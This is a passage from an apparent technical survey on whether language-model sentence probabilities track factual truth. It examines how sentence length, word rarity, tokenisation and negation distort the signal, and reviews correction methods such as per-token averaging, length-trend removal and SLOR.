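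The newest work describes the frequency baseline with a single number. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, show that each prediction in the models they studied, which include versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, approximately follows

P(*w* | *c*) ∝ P(*w*)^λ × *L*(*w*)

Here *L*(*w*) is the support the word gets from the context, and λ measures how strongly the prediction relies on word frequency. Frequency has its full effect at λ = 1 and no effect at λ = 0. When λ is negative, frequency lowers the probability of common words.

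They measured λ at every position in 200 passages from Wikipedia. It was high at the start of a passage and fell quickly as context grew. Shuffling the tokens kept it high throughout, so the fall depends on informative context and not just on the number of tokens. When they joined two articles into one passage, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. λ generally settled at lower values in larger models, and it went slightly below zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

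This suggests that word frequency matters most for the kind of sentence we want to check. A free-standing statement is short and has nothing before it, so much of it falls where λ is high. Large models may do better, but even a low λ doesn't make rare words as probable as common ones. An accurate model has to give a rare word a low probability in most places, because some other word usually comes next.

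When Liu and colleagues reduced λ to 65% of its usual value, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made 14.3% fewer errors on school maths problems. In one problem, a girl invites four friends and shares cookies with them. At the usual value, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left out the girl herself. The word "invited", which led to the right answer, already had a probability of 16%, but a comma and the word "and" were more probable. Reducing λ lowered errors in all nine models tested, at the best setting for each, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. This is modest evidence that the frequency baseline pushes models towards wrong answers.

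### How much rare words cost

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, measured the effect of rare words on whole sentences. They started with BLiMP, a test of matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences that covers 67 types of contrast. For each of three word-frequency bands, they generated 67,000 new pairs using nouns, verbs and adjectives from that band, and left names and words like "the" and "by" unchanged.

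They measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about once per million words and each extra point means ten times as often. The common band runs from 3.5 to 5.5 (as in "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene"), the rare band from 2.4 to 3.2 ("All fitters are lauded by most laymen"), and the very rare band from 1.2 to 2.2 ("These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman").

White and Arase tested seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and three instruction-tuned models. In every base model, log-probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer. From the most common words to the rarest, it dropped by an average of 2.58 nats per word, with individual models ranging from 2.20 to 2.89. Over an eight-word sentence, that adds up to about 20 nats, which makes a sentence of the rarest words several hundred million times less probable than one of the most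 common words.

The frequency term alone would predict a fall of about this size. The average Zipf score of the replaced words was 2.17 points lower in the very rare band than in the common one, equivalent to a fall of 5.0 nats per replaced word. A little over three in eight words were replacements, so the average fall over all words would be about 2.1 nats. The two figures needn't match exactly, because 2.58 comes from comparing the extremes of the frequency range and 2.1 from comparing the averages of two bands.

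Probability may also fall partly because sentences with rare words describe things people seldom have reason to write about, such as a gasman lugging enterprisers. White and Arase checked pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, against a large collection of American English. In the common band, 17.7% of the pairs never occurred in the collection, compared with 86.3% in the very rare band.

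Rare words had much less effect when the task was to choose between two matched sentences. The base models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 77.5% of pairs with common words and 76.0% of pairs with very rare words. Both sentences in a pair contain similar rare words, so most of the reduction in probability cancels out. But accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on one set of passive sentences, which require the model to have learned whether a particular verb can take an object. Facts about obscure people and places may be more like this case, since general rules of grammar don't help with them.

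### Rare words split into more tokens

Length and rarity are hard to separate because rare words usually take more tokens. In FreqBLiMP, the grammatical sentences in the common and very rare bands both average about 7.85 words, but the common ones average 9.73 tokens and the very rare ones 14.00.

This follows from how developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, one of the most widely used methods. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 32,000 tokens. Common words soon become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

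Splitting a word needn't change its probability. If a tokeniser splits "hello" into "he" and "llo", the probabilities of the two pieces could multiply to exactly what the whole word would have received. Lesci and colleagues prove that this would happen in a perfect model. To test real models, they compared strings that only just made it into the vocabulary with strings that only just missed it, which are similar in other ways. Comparing all whole words with all split words would have been misleading, because whole words are also more common.

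Strings that were single tokens received more probability than strings split into several tokens. The difference was about 1 nat in models with 850 million parameters, which makes the string 2.7 times as probable, and it reached 2.88 nats in models with fewer than 100 million. Since the difference shrank with model size in this study, it may be smaller in today's much larger models.

A rare word lowers a sentence's log-probability mostly because it is rare, and splitting the word spreads that drop over several tokens. Averaging per word can therefore give a very different result from averaging per token. Suppose an average sentence from the common band has a log-probability of −40 and one from the very rare band has −60. The rare sentence scores 2.5 nats lower per word but only 0.2 nats lower per token, because we divide its total by 14.00 tokens instead of 9.73.

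Misspellings are often both very rare and split into several tokens. "Hydrogen" may be a single token, but "hydorgen" is so rare that it will almost certainly be split. Suppose one writer in a thousand misspells the word, and one in fifty of those misspellings is "hydorgen". The misspelling would then lower the sentence's log-probability by 10.8 nats even under a perfect model, and the splitting may lower it further under an imperfect one. "The atomic number of hydorgen is 1" would be less probable than "The atomic number of hydrogen is 2", unless the model gave "1" at least 50,000 times the probability of "2".

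## How badly do length and word frequency distort a ranking of unrelated sentences?

Azaria and Mitchell show the problem with a set of example sentences small enough to check by hand. For each sentence, they give its probability under OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model, and the output of their internal-state classifier. They refer to 14 statements, but their table has 17, ten true and seven false. Here they are from most to least probable, with the probabilities converted to nats.

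| Statement | Label | Log-probability (nats) | Nats per word | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | False | −14.5 | −3.61 | 0.03 |
| Harry Potter is real | False | −18.5 | −4.62 | 0.00 |
| Harry Potter is fictional | True | −20.3 | −5.07 | 0.93 |
| The Earth is flat like a pancake | False | −21.7 | −3.10 | 0.01 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | True | −22.0 | −3.66 | 0.99 |
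| Humans don't need water | False | −22.1 | −5.51 | 0.03 |
| Jennifer Aniston is an actress | True | −22.4 | −4.48 | 1.00 |
| The world is round and rotates | True | −24.2 | −4.04 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | False | −25.2 | −4.20 | 0.08 |
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | False | −26.1 | −4.35 | 0.00 |
| Harry Potter is an imaginary figure | True | −30.4 | −5.07 | 0.84 |
| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | True | −31.2 | −5.20 | 0.64 |
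| The sun protects Earth from heat | False | −31.5 | −5.25 | 0.38 |
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | True | −34.9 | −4.37 | 0.90 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | True | −35.1 | −7.02 | 0.05 |
| The sun is hot, and it radiates its heat to Earth | True | −39.1 | −3.56 | 0.96 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | True | −47.9 | −7.99 | 0.71 |

The two most probable statements are false, and the four least probable are all true. The ten true and seven false statements form 70 true-false pairs. The true statement is more probable in only 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.24, far worse than guessing. Taking the *less* probable statement as true would give 0.76.

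In the sentences about Kevin Durant, who plays basketball, a rare word and a typing error each lower the log-probability more than a change that makes the sentence false. Replacing "basketball" with "baseball" in "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" lowers it by 4.1 nats, so the true sentence is about 63 times as probable as the false one. Replacing "basketball player" with "basketeer", a rare word for the same thing, lowers it by 13.1 nats. Swapping two letters in his surname lowers it by 26.0 nats, about six times as much as the change to "baseball".

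### Dividing by the number of words

Dividing each log-probability by the number of words raises the AUROC to 0.40, meaning the true statement scores higher in 28 of the 70 pairs. This corrects the order of some pairs but puts others that were correct in the wrong order.

Dividing log probability by the number of words corrects the ranking of the two sentences about water. The true sentence has eight words and the false one has four, and the true one's total log probability is 12.9 nats lower. Per word, the true sentence scores −4.37 and the false one −5.51, so the true sentence ranks higher.

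The opposite happens with Jennifer Aniston. The true sentence "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" is more probable than "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", but only by 2.8 nats. That is less than the 4.48 nats that each word of the shorter sentence averages, so adding "not" improves the score per word and puts the false sentence ahead. "Like a pancake" has the same effect because it adds three words at 2.4 nats each, and "The Earth is flat like a pancake" ends up with the best score per word of all 17 statements.

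Dividing by the number of words doesn't correct for rare words either. The sentences containing "Basketeer" and the misspelled "Duarnt" stay at the bottom of the ranking. Without these two sentences, the AUROC would be 0.30 for raw probability and 0.50 for the per-word score, so they account for only part of the poor result.

The classifier, which Azaria and Mitchell trained on other statements, ranks 68 of the 70 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.97. Both errors involve "basketeer".

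These figures don't estimate how well the methods work in general, because Azaria and Mitchell chose the sentences to illustrate the problem. They say they included the first two pairs, about water and the sun, to show the effect of length. Anyone could get a low AUROC from any language model by pairing short, familiar falsehoods with long-winded truths. The examples show that the distortion can be larger than the effect of truth, but they don't show how large it usually is.

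### Signal and spread

A simple model shows what to expect from an ordinary collection of sentences. Suppose that being true raises a sentence's log-probability by *d* nats on average. Suppose also that the scores of true sentences and of false sentences each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* nats, which comes from everything other than truth, including length, rare words and topic.

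Now pick one true sentence and one false sentence at random and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. The difference is *d* on average. Its standard deviation is *s* times √2, because both sentences vary independently. AUROC is the chance that this difference is greater than zero, so

AUROC = Φ(*d* / (*s*√2))

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Medical researchers use the same approach to judge how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the general version, in which the two groups can have different standard deviations and the square root of the sum of their squares replaces *s*√2.

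Suppose *d* is 4 nats, close to the gap between "basketball" and "baseball". If sentence lengths have a standard deviation of four tokens, and each token lowers the log probability by about 3 nats, then length alone gives an *s* of 12. The AUROC is then 0.59, not much better than guessing. If the sentences are so similar that *s* is only 2, the AUROC is 0.92, even though the language model has learned the same facts in both cases.

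The AUROC depends only on the ratio of *d* to *s*, which *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* calls by its standard name, *d*′. With *s* at 12, an AUROC of 0.90 would require a *d* of 21.7 nats, so being true would have to make a sentence nearly three billion times as probable.

### Random noise and systematic bias

In this model, random variation can pull the AUROC down towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't explain the 0.24 for the example sentences. That result comes mostly from systematic differences between the true and false sentences. The true ones average 6.3 words and the false ones 5.3, and both of the sentences with odd words are true. On average, the log probability of the true sentences is 8.0 nats lower. Putting the two groups' averages and standard deviations into the general formula gives an AUROC of 0.22, close to the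 0.24 found by counting pairs.

A systematic difference in length or word frequency between the true and false sentences raises or lowers *d*. Suppose again, for illustration, that being true adds 4 nats to a sentence's log probability and each token subtracts 3. If the true sentences are two tokens longer on average, they lose 6 nats and average 2 nats below the false ones. If the false sentences are two tokens longer, the true ones average 10 nats above them.

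| Average length | Lead of true sentences (nats) | AUROC if *s* = 12 | AUROC if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +4 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| True sentences two tokens longer | −2 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| False sentences two tokens longer | +10 | 0.72 | above 0.99 |

Reducing the random variation helps when the groups have equal lengths, but it makes the result worse when the true sentences are longer. The bottom row is more likely to mislead readers of a published result, because an AUROC of 0.72 looks respectable even though truth contributes only 4 of the 10 nats behind it. Testing more sentences would measure the 0.72 more precisely, but it would be just as misleading.

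A ranking can also be biased when all the sentences have nearly the same length. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between truth and log-probability in sets of statements built from a fixed template. For "The city of [city] is in [country]", the correlation in LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85, but it fell to −0.63 when they added "not" to every statement. For translations of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

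Their explanation is that after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. If half the statements are true and the scores follow normal distributions, the two correlations for cities correspond to AUROCs of about 0.99 and 0.13. In a collection that mixed both kinds of statement, the two effects would partly cancel, and the weak result would look like random noise even though probability would be a strong guide to truth in one half and strongly misleading in the other.

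### Measurements on thousands of statements

In the best recent measurement on mixed true and false statements, Srey and colleagues found that log-probability separated the two with an AUROC of 0.725 in English. This is an average over 12 model sizes from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The largest has 14 billion parameters, so much larger models could do better. If the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.725 means that true statements score about 0.85 standard deviations higher on average. The best possible threshold would then label about two thirds of the statements correctly, compared with half for guessing.

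This is far better than the 0.24 from the example sentences, but the statements are more alike than a random mixture would be. They are short, and each is ranked only against others on the same topic, with the results averaged over six topics. Using perplexity to correct for length made almost no difference, which suggests that length didn't distort these rankings much. Dividing by length helped somewhat in the grammar tests by Hu and colleagues, who pooled more varied sentences.

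The same statements gave weaker results in other languages. The AUROC for log-probability was 0.675 in Spanish and 0.661 in German, but only 0.560 in Thai and 0.550 in Hindi. Translation doesn't change which statements are true, so an AUROC measured in English is weak evidence of how well probability works in a language the model handles less well. Srey and colleagues found that the other methods they tested also did worse in Hindi and Thai, so the weakness isn't limited to sentence probability.

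Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, ran a similar test on 13,600 statements based on Wikipedia. They made each false statement by replacing the end of a true one with another of the same type, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". They scored each statement by its average log-probability per token, using eight Falcon, Mistral and Mixtral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They then calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is also higher when true statements rank above false ones, and is 0.5 for guessing when half the statements are true.

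Average log-probability did better than guessing in every model, but on average it scored 0.3 below a classifier trained on internal states. The classifier averaged about 0.93 on the seven models with listed figures, so log-probability scored roughly 0.63. In models without instruction tuning, log-probability did better than asking the model for its confidence. Mahaut and colleagues note that these were simple facts and warn that log-probability could do worse on longer sentences, even equally simple ones.

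### Where the false statements come from

These results also depend on how researchers produce false statements. In an early comparison, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021) found that claims Wikipedia doesn't support had higher perplexity on average than claims it supports. For example, the supported claim "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 97, while the unsupported claim "All dogs speak English fluently" had a perplexity of 328. The claim about dogs is easy to catch because hardly anyone would write it. A false claim that people often write, such as "The Earth is flat", would probably be harder to catch.

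Random replacement can also favour true statements by changing how often common values appear. The English statements that Srey and colleagues used probably come from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, since they cover the same six topics and are almost equal in number. For five of those topics, Azaria and Mitchell made each false statement by taking a value from another row of the same table, and drew again if it matched the true value. Redrawing makes common values rarer among the false statements than among the true ones.

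Suppose 80% of the elements in a table are solids and the rest are gases. Then 80% of the true statements contain "solid". False statements contain it only when the element is a gas, so 20% of them do. A score that always ranks "solid" above "gas" would have an AUROC of 0.80 without any information about individual elements. Real tables have more varied columns, so the effect on the 0.725 is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

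In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found that models consistently gave some values a lower perplexity regardless of the subject of the sentence. They also object that many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", are too implausible to be a fair test.

They therefore built a harder collection for each of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. For every true statement, they put all the other values from the collection into the same template and measured the model's perplexity on each result. They kept a true statement only if it ranked among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the fact. They then chose a false version at random, favouring those with lower perplexity, from those whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one.

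A perplexity 1.1 times as high is a difference of only 0.095 nats per token, or about 1 nat over a ten-token sentence. The true statement could therefore be only slightly more probable than the false one, and it was often less probable. For Llama 2-7b, the new collection has 1,570 statements, half of them true, compared with 5,472 on the same five topics in the original. The selection guarantees that perplexity will do badly, so the result doesn't estimate how often perplexity fails. It does show that, for hundreds of facts the model seemed to have learned, the model gave some false alternative about the same probability as the truth, or a higher one. Random replacement would usually miss these alternatives, so an AUROC measured with random falsehoods is likely to be too high for plausible ones.

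## If length and wording are matched, does probability pick out the true sentence?

When a true and a false sentence are matched in length and wording, a language model usually gives the true one a higher probability if it states a well-known fact without the word "not". But matching doesn't remove all the distortion, and in certain kinds of pairs the false sentence gets the higher probability most of the time.

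When two sentences differ in one word, the probabilities of the words before it are the same and cancel out, as in the pair about hydrogen. But a common word still starts with an advantage over a rare one, which is why the poorly informed model in the Aruba example ranked "London" above "Oranjestad".

Researchers can't remove this head start from a single pair, but they can stop it from inflating the results of a whole test by making each word the right answer equally often. Always choosing the most common word then works no better than guessing. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark drew the countries for their false statements about cities in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" wasn't much more likely to be true than one ending in a country with few large cities.

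### Plausible and implausible events

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best results for matched pairs, using about 2,000 English sentences. Some pairs differed by one word, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Others swapped the two participants, making the event either impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") or just unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters.

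The plausible sentence had the higher total log-probability in 91% to 97% of the pairs about things like awards and laptops, but in only 71% to 82% of pairs like the one about the nanny. The average ratings of human participants favored the plausible sentence in 95% of these harder pairs. The harder pairs are also better matched, because both sentences contain exactly the same words and so have the same length and word frequencies. To get them right, a model must have learned which of the two people usually does the tutoring, not just that nannies and boys often appear together.

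Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly which sentence was plausible, using four different prompts. The instruction-tuned Mistral got 84% of the nanny pairs right with one prompt, compared with 73% using log-probability, but it scored 50%, which is chance, with another. Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt. A good prompt can therefore beat log-probability, but someone has to find one for each model, while log-probability worked reasonably well in all six.

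Instruction tuning didn't make log-probability more reliable. On the nanny pairs, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 82% to 73% and Falcon's from 79% to 74%, mostly because of errors on sentences in the active voice.

The words after the deciding word can make the comparison less reliable, even when they are the same in both sentences. Kauf and colleagues tested sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." This makes sense if the previous sentence says that she dressed up as a canary, but not if it says that Anna was a cute child. Only the context changes, so the frequency of "beak" doesn't affect the comparison. The models gave the deciding word, here "beak", a higher probability in the sensible context in 90% to 99% of cases, but they gave the whole sentence a higher probability there in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is less surprising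 even without the costume, and in some cases the later words were more probable in the context that made no sense.

All these results are about plausibility, not truth. "The nanny tutored the boy" doesn't refer to any particular nanny, and an actor may well have won a battle. The participants rated how common or likely such events are, and people also write about common events in these words more often. Factual statements are often harder to judge. France and Germany are both plausible birthplaces for a novelist, so a model can only choose between them for Victor Hugo if it has learned something about him.

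### Impossible events with familiar words

The plausible sentences in those pairs describe typical events, so the results don't show whether the models distinguish what is possible from what is usual. Michaelov and colleagues separated the two by giving the same sentence five endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end with "doctor", which is typical, with "patient" or "guest", which are unusual but possible, or with "medication" or "stamp", which are impossible. "Patient" and "medication" are related to disease, but "guest" and "stamp" are not.

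They used 154 English pairs for each comparison and tested base models from ten families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs in which the possible sentence was more probable than the impossible one.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range across models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% | 98.1% |
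| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% | 97.4% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% | 79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% | 79.4% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% | 31.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B made no errors when a typical ending was paired with an unrelated impossible one. When the possible ending was unusual and unrelated, and the impossible one was related, it gave the impossible ending the higher probability in more than two thirds of the pairs. A similar test in Mandarin, with 57 pairs, gave accuracies of 22% to 50% on this hardest comparison.

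Michaelov and colleagues then checked which properties of the two words predicted whether a language model would rank a pair correctly. They put relatedness, typicality and frequency into one statistical model to measure each effect with the others held constant. Accuracy was higher when the possible word was more common, more typical or more closely related to its context, and lower when the same was true of the impossible word. The statistical evidence was strongest for frequency, so the one word that differed within each pair clearly influenced the result.

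The problem persisted in larger models. The researchers tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Accuracy generally improved on the other comparisons, but it never rose above chance on pairs like "guest" and "medication". Among the fully trained models from other families, Gemma 2 9B scored lowest, at 16.8%, and the much smaller BLOOM 1.7B scored highest, at 42.6%. All of these models are small by today's standards. Kauf and colleagues note that developers are restricting access to log-probabilities for newer models, which makes such tests difficult to repeat on the largest ones.

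These pairs were designed to be difficult, and they cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a person or animal could do, so they don't measure how often probability fails on ordinary claims. But they show that familiar associations can outweigh a model's information about what is possible. Probability could fail in the same way when a surprising truth is paired with a false sentence whose words often occur together.

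### Why "not" reverses the order

Negation can make a false sentence more probable than the true one, even when a model has learned the fact. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words, log-probability had a strong positive correlation with truth, but adding "not" made the correlation negative because the familiar ending stayed the most probable.

Matching length and wording doesn't help, because adding "not" to both sentences of a pair makes the true one false and the false one true. Suppose a model ranks 95% of the pairs about cities correctly without "not". If adding "not" doesn't change which country's sentence gets the higher probability, the model will rank only 5% of the new pairs correctly.

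The order could reverse even in a model that takes "not" into account, so a reversal doesn't prove that the model ignores the word. "The city of Paris is in" has one true ending among the world's countries, while "The city of Paris is not in" has nearly 200. If a model responds to "not" by moving 90% of its probability to the true endings and splitting it evenly between 190 countries, each of them gets about 0.5%. The remaining 10% stays on "France", so the false sentence is still about 21 times as probable as any of the true ones.

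The way people write makes this worse. They usually write that something "is not in" a place only when they expect the reader to think it is. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that Paris is not in Italy, so true negative statements are rare in text even though there are many of them.

Comparing a statement with its own negation doesn't solve the problem either. "Paris is not in Italy" has one more word than "Paris is in Italy", and "is in" is much more common than "is not in". The sentence without "not" would probably score higher whether or not it was true.

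### Choosing the true sentence from several

Tests of factual knowledge often match a true sentence with several false versions of it. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such test, FACTOR, built from Wikipedia, news articles and experts' answers to questions. Each item consists of the beginning of a document, the true sentence that comes next, and three false versions of that sentence, which a language model wrote by making small edits. In one true sentence, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes the year to 1987, and in another he declines the position. A model gets an item right if it assigns the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, given the text before it.

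Muhlgay and colleagues tested models with up to 66 billion parameters. The best scores were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on the experts' answers, compared with 25% for guessing. These scores look low partly because the true sentence has to outscore three others. If the four sentences' scores vary independently and by the same amount, 58% correct with four options corresponds to about 78% with two.

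The false sentences were also unusually hard to reject. Muhlgay and colleagues discarded any false version that the smallest GPT-2 scored more than 0.2 nats per token below the true one, but set no limit on how far above it a false version could score. The results therefore don't estimate how well probability would do against randomly chosen falsehoods, and the same is true of results on the harder collections that Servedio and colleagues built.

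A model can give a true sentence a higher score than its matched false version and still be unlikely to write the true one, because other false sentences could take its place. Muhlgay and colleagues took pairs from the Wikipedia test, gave two models the text up to the point where the true and false versions diverged, and had people check what the models wrote next. The checkers set aside continuations that didn't address the fact in question. When OPT-66B had scored the true sentence higher, 46.6% of the remaining continuations were true, compared with 4.6% when it had scored the false one higher. The matched comparison was therefore informative, but even when the model had ranked the pair correctly, more than half of the relevant continuations were false.

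### Balanced answers and longer lists

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) uses longer lists of alternatives. It tests 7,731 facts of 60 kinds, such as the capitals of countries. For each fact, it puts every possible answer into the same sentence and checks whether the right one gives the highest total log-probability. In the paper's illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2 nats, ahead of the same sentence with "Bandar Seri Begawan" (−7.1), "Thimphu" (−8.4) or "Buenos Aires" (−9.8). Within each kind of fact, every answer is correct equally often, so a model can't score better by always favouring a common name.

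Random guessing would score 4.7%. GPT-2 scored 13.5%, and OPT-6.7b, the model behind Azaria and Mitchell's table of example sentences, scored 43.8%. Llama-2-13b scored highest, at 66.9%. That is a strong result, because choosing among so many answers is much harder than choosing between two. But for about a third of the facts, Llama-2-13b gave at least one false sentence a higher probability than the true one.

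Wiland and colleagues also tried averaging the log-probability over tokens instead of adding it up, and this generally made the models less accurate. They illustrate why with the word "souvenir", which a tokeniser might split into "so", "uven" and "ir". After the earlier pieces, "ir" is almost certain, so it raises the average whether or not "souvenir" is the right word. Averaging can therefore give long answers an unfair advantage, although adding can also treat them unfairly by putting them at a disadvantage.

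Newer models don't necessarily do better on this test. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran it on several instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.2%, Gemma-3-12B 53.9% and Qwen3.5-9B 51.0%. The original Gemma-7B, an older and smaller base model, scored 62.4%. Instruction tuning could be part of the reason, but the models also differ in training data and size, so this comparison can't confirm it.

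Even when the sentences in a list have matched wording, the wording they share still affects their scores. Kissling and colleagues turned the scores in each list into shares that add up to 1 and treated the largest share as the model's confidence in its answer. When they used one wording per fact, this confidence was usually too high. It differed from accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19 in Gemma-3-12B.

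They then put each fact into five wordings and averaged the confidence in the chosen answer, counting it as zero in any wording where another answer scored highest. The gaps fell to 3 and 5 points. An answer that scores highest in one wording may not in another, so a large lead in a single matched comparison can give a false impression of certainty.

Models are much more likely to choose the right answer for facts that appear often in their training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports results for small models on a larger version of BEAR with 40,916 facts. A Llama-type model with 208 million parameters chose the right answer for 83.8% of the facts that occurred at least 1,024 times, but for only 17.3% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 18.2%, which implies that fewer than 2% of the facts were in the frequent group. A model with 360 million parameters scored similarly, with 82.0%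 on the frequent facts and 19.3% on the rest.

Larger models score higher on BEAR, which suggests that they learn many more facts, but matching length and wording can't make up for a fact that a model hasn't learned. In a matched pair about an obscure person or place, one sentence may get a higher probability simply because it contains a more common name.

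## Can the score be corrected for length and word frequency?

When no matched sentence is available, the score can be corrected instead. How well a score separates true sentences from false ones depends on the ratio of *d*, how much higher true sentences score on average, to *s*, the spread in scores caused by everything else. Differences in length and word frequency increase *s*, so removing their effect should help, as long as the correction doesn't also remove much of *d*.

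### Dividing by length

The usual correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Bakman and colleagues write it as a product in which every token's probability has the exponent 1/*n*:

P(*t*₁)^(1/*n*) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁)^(1/*n*) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)^(1/*n*)

This equals 1 divided by the perplexity, so it ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does.

The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser. "Oranjestad" has ten letters, but it might be one token for one model and four for another. For this reason, some evaluations divide the score by the number of characters instead, according to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models.

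Dividing by length tends to overcorrect. Vashurin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate German sentences into English, then fitted straight lines to several measures of its uncertainty against output length. With lengths and scores rescaled, uncertainty based on total probability rose with length, with a slope of 0.445. Two measures based on per-token averages fell. Perplexity had a slope of −0.076, and mean token entropy, which averages how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, had a slope of −0.113. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so it didn't explain these trends. Averaging reversed the length bias and made it much weaker, but didn't remove it.

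One likely cause is that the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict. Suppose a sentence loses *a* nats for getting started and *b* nats for each token:

log P(*s*) ≈ −(*a* + *b* × *n*)

Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, *n*, gives −(*b* + *a*/*n*), which still depends on length. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 2.5, a five-token sentence averages −3.7 nats per token and a twenty-token sentence averages −2.8. The longer sentence scores better only because the starting penalty, *a*, is divided among more tokens.

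Averaging also gives every token the same weight. Asked which planet is known as the Red Planet, a model might answer "Mars is the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers the question, and the rest is easy to predict. If "Mars" has a log-probability of −3 and the other four words have −0.1 each, the average is −0.68, which hides most of the model's doubt. The method that Bakman and colleagues propose, MARS, instead gives each token a weight of

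1/(2*n*) + *u*/2

where *u* is the token's share of the answer's meaning, as estimated by a small separate model. If "Mars" had the whole share, its weight would be 0.6 and the score would drop to −1.84. They report that this weighting improved on plain averaging across three sets of questions and five models. But it needs a question to determine which words matter, and a free-standing statement doesn't come with one.

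### Removing the trend with length

Vashurin and colleagues' own remedy, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, estimates the effect of length from data. It takes a collection of outputs, fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty *u* of each from its length, and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted values:

corrected *u* = *u* − (*α* × *n* + *β*)

The difference, called a residual, measures how much more or less uncertain an output is than usual for its length. The made-up line above predicts a log-probability of −18.5 for five tokens and −56 for twenty. A five-token sentence at −20 is therefore 1.5 nats below the prediction, and a twenty-token sentence at −50 is 6 nats above it. The longer sentence ranks higher by residual, although its total log-probability is 30 nats lower.

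The researchers tested the method on translation, one-sentence summaries of news articles and school maths problems, using models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They discarded the most uncertain outputs and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is as good as possible. The table shows the average gain from the correction, with translation quality measured by COMET, an automatic rating system.

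| Original score | Translation | Summaries | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

The best score for Llama's Czech–English translations rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which is a useful gain, but many errors still go undetected. For summaries and maths problems, where length is related to quality, the researchers used a version of the method that preserves that relationship.

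They didn't test it on collections of true and false statements, but we can estimate its effect in the earlier illustration, where being true adds 4 nats, each token subtracts 3, and the true sentences are two tokens longer. Suppose that lengths have a standard deviation of four tokens and that everything else, such as rare words and topic, adds a spread of 6 nats. The AUROC of the raw score is then 0.46. A line fitted to the whole collection has a slope of −2.88 nats per token, close to the actual −3, and the residuals of the true sentences are 3.76 nats higher on average. The AUROC rises to 0.67, a large improvement for a method that needs no true/false labels. Raising it further would require reducing the 6-nat spread from rare words, topic and other factors.

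### Subtracting word frequency

The best-known correction for rare words is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. It subtracts the log-probability of drawing the sentence's tokens at random according to how common they are, and then divides by length:

SLOR(*s*) = [log P(*s*) − Σ log P(*t*ₖ)] / *n*

If we write log P(*s*) as a sum over tokens, this becomes

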